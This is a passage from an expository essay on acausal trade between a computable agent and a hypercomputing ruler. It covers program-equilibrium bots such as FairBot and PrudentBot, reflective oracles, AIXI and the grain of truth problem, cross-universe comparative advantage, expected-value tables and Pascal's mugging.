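FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which wastes money. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which needs two proofs before it cooperates. One is that its partner will cooperate with it. The other, for which it may also assume that arithmetic is consistent, is that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. With the payoffs of the earlier twin dilemma, each program on the left gets these amounts in dollars:

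| | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| PrudentBot | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Always cooperates | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators with the example of a cold virus. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker. It doesn't, but nobody repays it by infecting their friends. A ruler who reasoned like PrudentBot would likewise give nothing to an agent that was going to build the monument anyway.

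FairBot's rule also works for a ruler who isn't computable. Suppose the ruler cures the disease if and only if arithmetic has a proof, of any length, that its partner builds the monument. Whether such a proof exists is a halting question, so no program could make the ruler's decision for every possible partner, but the box can. The agent is an ordinary program that searches all proofs up to some length for a proof that the ruler will cure the disease, and builds the monument if it finds one.

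If the agent builds the monument, arithmetic can prove that it does by tracing the agent's finite run, so the ruler cures the disease. Arithmetic therefore proves that if the agent can find a proof that the ruler cures the disease, the ruler does cure it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length. If the limit is high enough, the agent finds the proof and builds the monument, and the ruler cures the disease. A computable agent can therefore trade with a non-computable partner if it has the right description of that partner.

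### Partners the agent can't reason about

The method fails if the ruler's good faith depends on something the agent can't prove. Suppose ZF is consistent, and the ruler cures only if the agent builds and the 748-state machine that looks for a contradiction in ZF never halts. The ruler gives the machine to the box, sees the red lamp and is ready to trade. But an agent that reasons in ZF can't prove that the machine never halts, so it can't prove that the ruler will cure anyone. It therefore doesn't build, and both sides lose the benefits of the trade.

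A partner can also be fair but reason in a system too strong for the agent. Such a system can be built by adding to arithmetic the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, then the axiom that the resulting system is consistent, and so on, K times. Barasz and colleagues define a program, WaitFairBot, that cooperates if the final system is consistent and proves that the agent cooperates. To prove that WaitFairBot will cooperate, the agent must first prove that this system is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem requires axioms the system lacks. Barasz and colleagues report that any program of PrudentBot's general type that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

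The agent could adopt stronger axioms, but some possible ruler would always reason in stronger ones. The ruler can solve the problem more easily. If it knows the agent's axioms, it can bind itself to a rule simple enough for the agent to reason about, perhaps by handing control of its box to an ordinary program. A ruler who wants monuments from weaker agents has a motive to do this.

The agent would still have to know which rule the ruler had chosen. Barasz and colleagues assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and they say their results do not yet imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-round dilemmas. Nobody can send code between worlds that never interact. The agent can only define a possible ruler and prove things about it, and those proofs don't establish whether any world contains such a ruler.

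### Putting both sides on one level

Another approach gives every agent and its world access to the same oracle. The main obstacle appears in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Two ordinary programs can't both predict each other perfectly in this game, because the loser would have foreseen the result and shown the other side. Giving both players a halting oracle doesn't help, because it lets them predict ordinary programs but not opponents who also consult the oracle.

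*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that avoids this problem by sometimes answering at random. Its questions have the form "does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?", and M may also consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer yes, no, or at random.

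A machine can ask an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were more than 1/2, this probability would be less than 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer no every time. If q were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2, which is consistent with the machine's behavior.

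An agent can use such an oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, which the agent scales to utilities of 1 and 0.75. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375,

and asks the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0. The same method works if the payoffs depend on other agents who are consulting the same oracle, because those agents are just part of the world that the machine describes.

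Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is best given what the others do. The agents follow causal decision theory, so each treats the other's choice as fixed. In the twin dilemma, both therefore defect and get only $1,000 each, even though they can model each other completely.

Reflective oracles are non-computable, but they need not be as powerful as the box with two lamps. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that at least one is limit-computable. Their program starts with rough answers to the first few questions, runs the relevant machines for a limited number of steps, and checks whether the answers are consistent with what the machines did. It then refines the answers and adds more questions, backtracking whenever it reaches a dead end. Each answer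 eventually converges.

Leike and colleagues also proved that no single method can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle, because the random answers hide too much information. But some reflective oracles do contain the solution. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) state in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with the help of some reflective oracle, including the distribution that is certain to produce the correct list of lamp colours.

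### AIXI and the grain of truth

AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, has our agent's problem in reverse, because it is non-computable but assumes that its environment is computable. It predicts its observations with a version of the universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) uses the arithmetical hierarchy to work out how far from computable AIXI is. AIXI's hypotheses don't include worlds that contain another AIXI, so two AIXIs could not model each other as partners.

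*Embedded Agency* calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment and have to be larger than it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tries to turn this kind of criticism into theorems. It studies a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) explains that this agent's actions aren't computable, so it isn't guaranteed to learn to predict them. Such failures can occur after unlucky choices, but nobody knows whether AIXI would make those choices.

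An AIXI in the ruler's position could predict our agent well enough. But it maximizes only the rewards that arrive through its own input channel, so a monument in another world would be worth nothing to it.

Economists call the more general difficulty the grain of truth problem. Agents can learn to predict each other only if each one's prior gives some weight to what the others actually do. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply has the same form, so each player's prior covers the other's strategy. But if the players also consider the strategy of copying the other player's last move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they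 consider.

With a reflective oracle, a very large class of strategies has the required property. It includes every computable strategy and the best replies of agents who are uncertain over the whole class. Wyeth and colleagues prove in full that players' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium in repeated games with known rules. If the players don't know the rules, they can pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again. Their strategies then also approach an equilibrium, and both the strategies and the oracle can be limit-computable.

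These results help our traders less than they seem to. The players learn by watching each other's moves, but the agent and the ruler will never see each other's. The players must also share an oracle. The ambiguous questions may have several consistent sets of answers, and the set the oracle gives determines which equilibrium everyone expects. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle, although they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption is even harder to justify for two worlds with different laws. An agent that uses a reflective oracle is also no longer computable, so this approach removes the inequality between our traders without explaining how they could trade despite it.

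### Doing better than mutual defection

*reflective oracles and superationality* examines whether agents with reflective oracles can do better than a Nash equilibrium. *cooperative oracles introduction* proposes an oracle for cases where several sets of answers are consistent. Roughly, it picks an outcome that can't be improved for one program without making it worse for another. Suppose two programs each cooperate with whatever probability the other does. Every shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and this oracle would pick 1. But it only chooses between consistent outcomes, so it can't make two agents cooperate if each would defect whatever it expected of the other. Wyeth suggests a cooperative oracle for agents who play against copies of themselves, but hasn't yet studied it.

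*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also changes the decision theory. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else and follow evidential decision theory, so they cooperate with their twins. They use a new universal predictor instead of a reflective oracle, but it too can predict worlds that contain other agents that use it.

The paper also gives a reason to expect similar agents if we use a prior that favours simple worlds. A world in which two agents reason alike has a shorter description than one in which they reason differently, because the description can specify their shared reasoning once.

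This suggests a way to trade without proofs. If the ruler decides whether to honour such deals by the same kind of reasoning as the agent, the agent's decision to build is evidence that the ruler will cure. This can hold even if the ruler uses the box for other purposes. But the strength of the evidence depends on how much a being with a hypercomputer would reason like us about this one question, and we don't know that.

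### What each side could offer

It is easy to imagine what the ruler could offer, since its world might support vastly more lives than ours. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai recalls an earlier suggestion that people who value every additional life equally should have been willing, before they knew which universe they were in, to trade influence in small universes for influence in large ones. Perhaps, then, they should act as if they had made that deal.

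Suppose two groups will each control half the resources of whichever universe they turn out to live in. One wants as many lives as possible, and the other wants above all to be in charge somewhere. They could agree that the second group will run everything in a small universe and the first will run everything in a large one. If they then find themselves in the small universe, the first group has to hand over its half and will never see anything in return. Dai accepts that many people won't be persuaded.

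It is less clear what a computable world could offer a ruler with a hypercomputer, because the ruler can run any program we can. Some people think universes will specialise, as countries do. Suppose the agent's world could build 100 monuments or cure 10 people, and the ruler's world could build 200 monuments or cure 1,000. The ruler wants to maximise the total number of monuments across both worlds, and the agent wants to maximise the total number of cures.

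| Arrangement | Monuments | Cures |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 200 | 10 |
| The agent builds monuments, and the ruler spends a tenth of its resources on cures | 280 | 100 |
| The agent builds monuments, and the ruler spends two-fifths of its resources on cures | 220 | 400 |

Both sides gain from either trade, even though the ruler's world is better at producing both things, because the ruler gives up five cures for each monument it builds and the agent gives up only a tenth of a cure. However, nobody can ship a monument between worlds, so the trade benefits only those who care about things they will never see.

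The example also assumes that the ruler's resources are limited. If the ruler's world can build infinitely many monuments without giving anything up, the ruler gains nothing from a hundred more. It would then trade only for something that has to be in the agent's world, such as good treatment of the people who live there, or an embassy of the ruler's civilisation in every universe. Even then, the agent might not get much in return. If others in the agent's world would build the embassy for less, the ruler would only have to offer slightly more than the builder gives up.

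### One deal in numbers

Suppose the monument costs the agent one life that it could have saved at home, and the ruler would save 500 lives in return. The agent gives a probability of 0.01 to the ruler's existing and keeping its side of the bargain if the agent builds. If the agent doesn't build, it expects nothing from the ruler. Building therefore has an expected net gain of

0.01 × 500 − 1 = 4 lives.

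The probability of 0.01 could come from a 10% chance that the ruler exists, a 50% chance that it wants a monument if it does, and a 20% chance that it reciprocates if both are true. All three guesses are very uncertain. If we halve each of them, their product falls to 0.00125 and the gain of 4 lives becomes a loss.

| Assumption | Extra chance of the cure if the agent builds | Value of the cure | Expected net gain |
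|---|---|---|---|
| The original deal | 0.01 | 500 | 4 |
| All three guesses halved | 0.00125 | 500 | −0.375 |
| A ruler who wants the monument would cure anyway nine times out of ten | 0.001 | 500 | −0.5 |
| The agent values lives in the other world at no more than 80 in total | 0.01 | 80 | −0.2 |

The agent breaks even at a probability of 1 in 500 if its gain is 500, or at 1 in 100 if it values the cure at 100. The third guess is easy to overlook, because the agent gains only from lives the ruler would not have saved otherwise.

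Very large offers cause the opposite problem. At a probability of one in a billion, a deal with a ruler who could save a trillion lives is worth 999 lives. A ruler with a hypercomputer might offer BB(1,000) lives, and an agent that counted them all equally would accept unless its credence was unimaginably small. In a similar case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward. A cap on the value of distant lives protects the agent from such offers, but a cap below 100 also rules out the modest deal above.

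Dai isn't sure whether trying to influence richer universes is a form of Pascal's mugging, but doesn't find the analogy very close. Dai proposes reaching a position from which our descendants could work out the right thing to do, partly by developing AI good enough at philosophy to correct its users' mistakes. Dai doesn't propose giving anyone anything yet.

### Partners nobody can check

The 10% chance that the ruler exists is open to question, because it depends on how the agent weights worlds it will never observe, and experience can't correct it. An agent who misjudges the ruler could go on building monuments for ever, whereas a merchant who trusts the wrong people loses money and becomes more careful. Dai similarly argues that without feedback, a mistake anywhere in a long chain of reasoning could waste enormous value.

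People sometimes keep bargains that the other side can't check, such as a promise to a dying friend, but the friend trusts the promise because she has known the other person for years. The agent has no such history with the ruler. It could try to learn what the inhabitants of other worlds want by simulating many computable worlds, but it can't simulate oracle worlds. It would have to assume that the inhabitants of oracle worlds want similar things, or prove it from a description of those worlds' laws.

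The agent also has endless possible partners. Barasz and colleagues note that for any program we choose, another program cooperates with everyone except that one, so no policy does best against every partner. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.009 to a second ruler, who dislikes monuments and will save 500 lives only if the agent doesn't build one. Building then raises the expected number of lives saved by only 0.5, which is less than the agent gives up to build it.

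A defender can reply that not every imaginable partner deserves equal weight. Barasz and colleagues doubt that programs that punish others for arbitrary reasons would arise naturally, though they haven't found an elegant way to make this precise. This reply justifies giving little weight to a ruler who rewards people at random, but a ruler who finds monuments ugly isn't obviously less likely than one who loves them. The agent would do better to offer something that many possible rulers would want and few would object to, if it could find such a thing.

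Some partners might make threats. A ruler could announce that it will infect a million people in its own world unless the agent builds the monument. A policy of refusing open threats should work well, because the ruler can find out exactly what the agent's program will do. But the policy wouldn't prevent the harm if the ruler had bound itself to carry out the threat regardless. Threats may also be hard to distinguish from offers. Suppose the ruler already cures the sick and says it will stop unless the agent builds the monument. Whether this is a threat depends on whether we think the agent was entitled to expect the cures.

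### The causal theorist's refusal

A causal decision theorist can accept every number in the original deal and still refuse it, because nothing the agent does at home changes what the ruler does. On this view, building the monument sacrifices one life and saves nobody. Logical and evidential decision theorists will object for the same reasons as in Newcomb's problem, and moving the predictor to an oracle world does not settle the dispute.

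The causal theorist may still build the monument if the agent might be a copy that the ruler is running, as in the earlier oracle-world case. But the ruler may not need to run a copy. Dai notes that the beings in an oracle world might ask their oracle questions whose answers depend on our decisions, so we could influence their world without being simulated in it. For example, the ruler could ask the box about a program that stops only if the agent builds the monument. If the box finds its answers without running the program, the agent cannot be a copy. The causal theorist will then save the one life at home, and the ruler will see this from the lamp and cure nobody.
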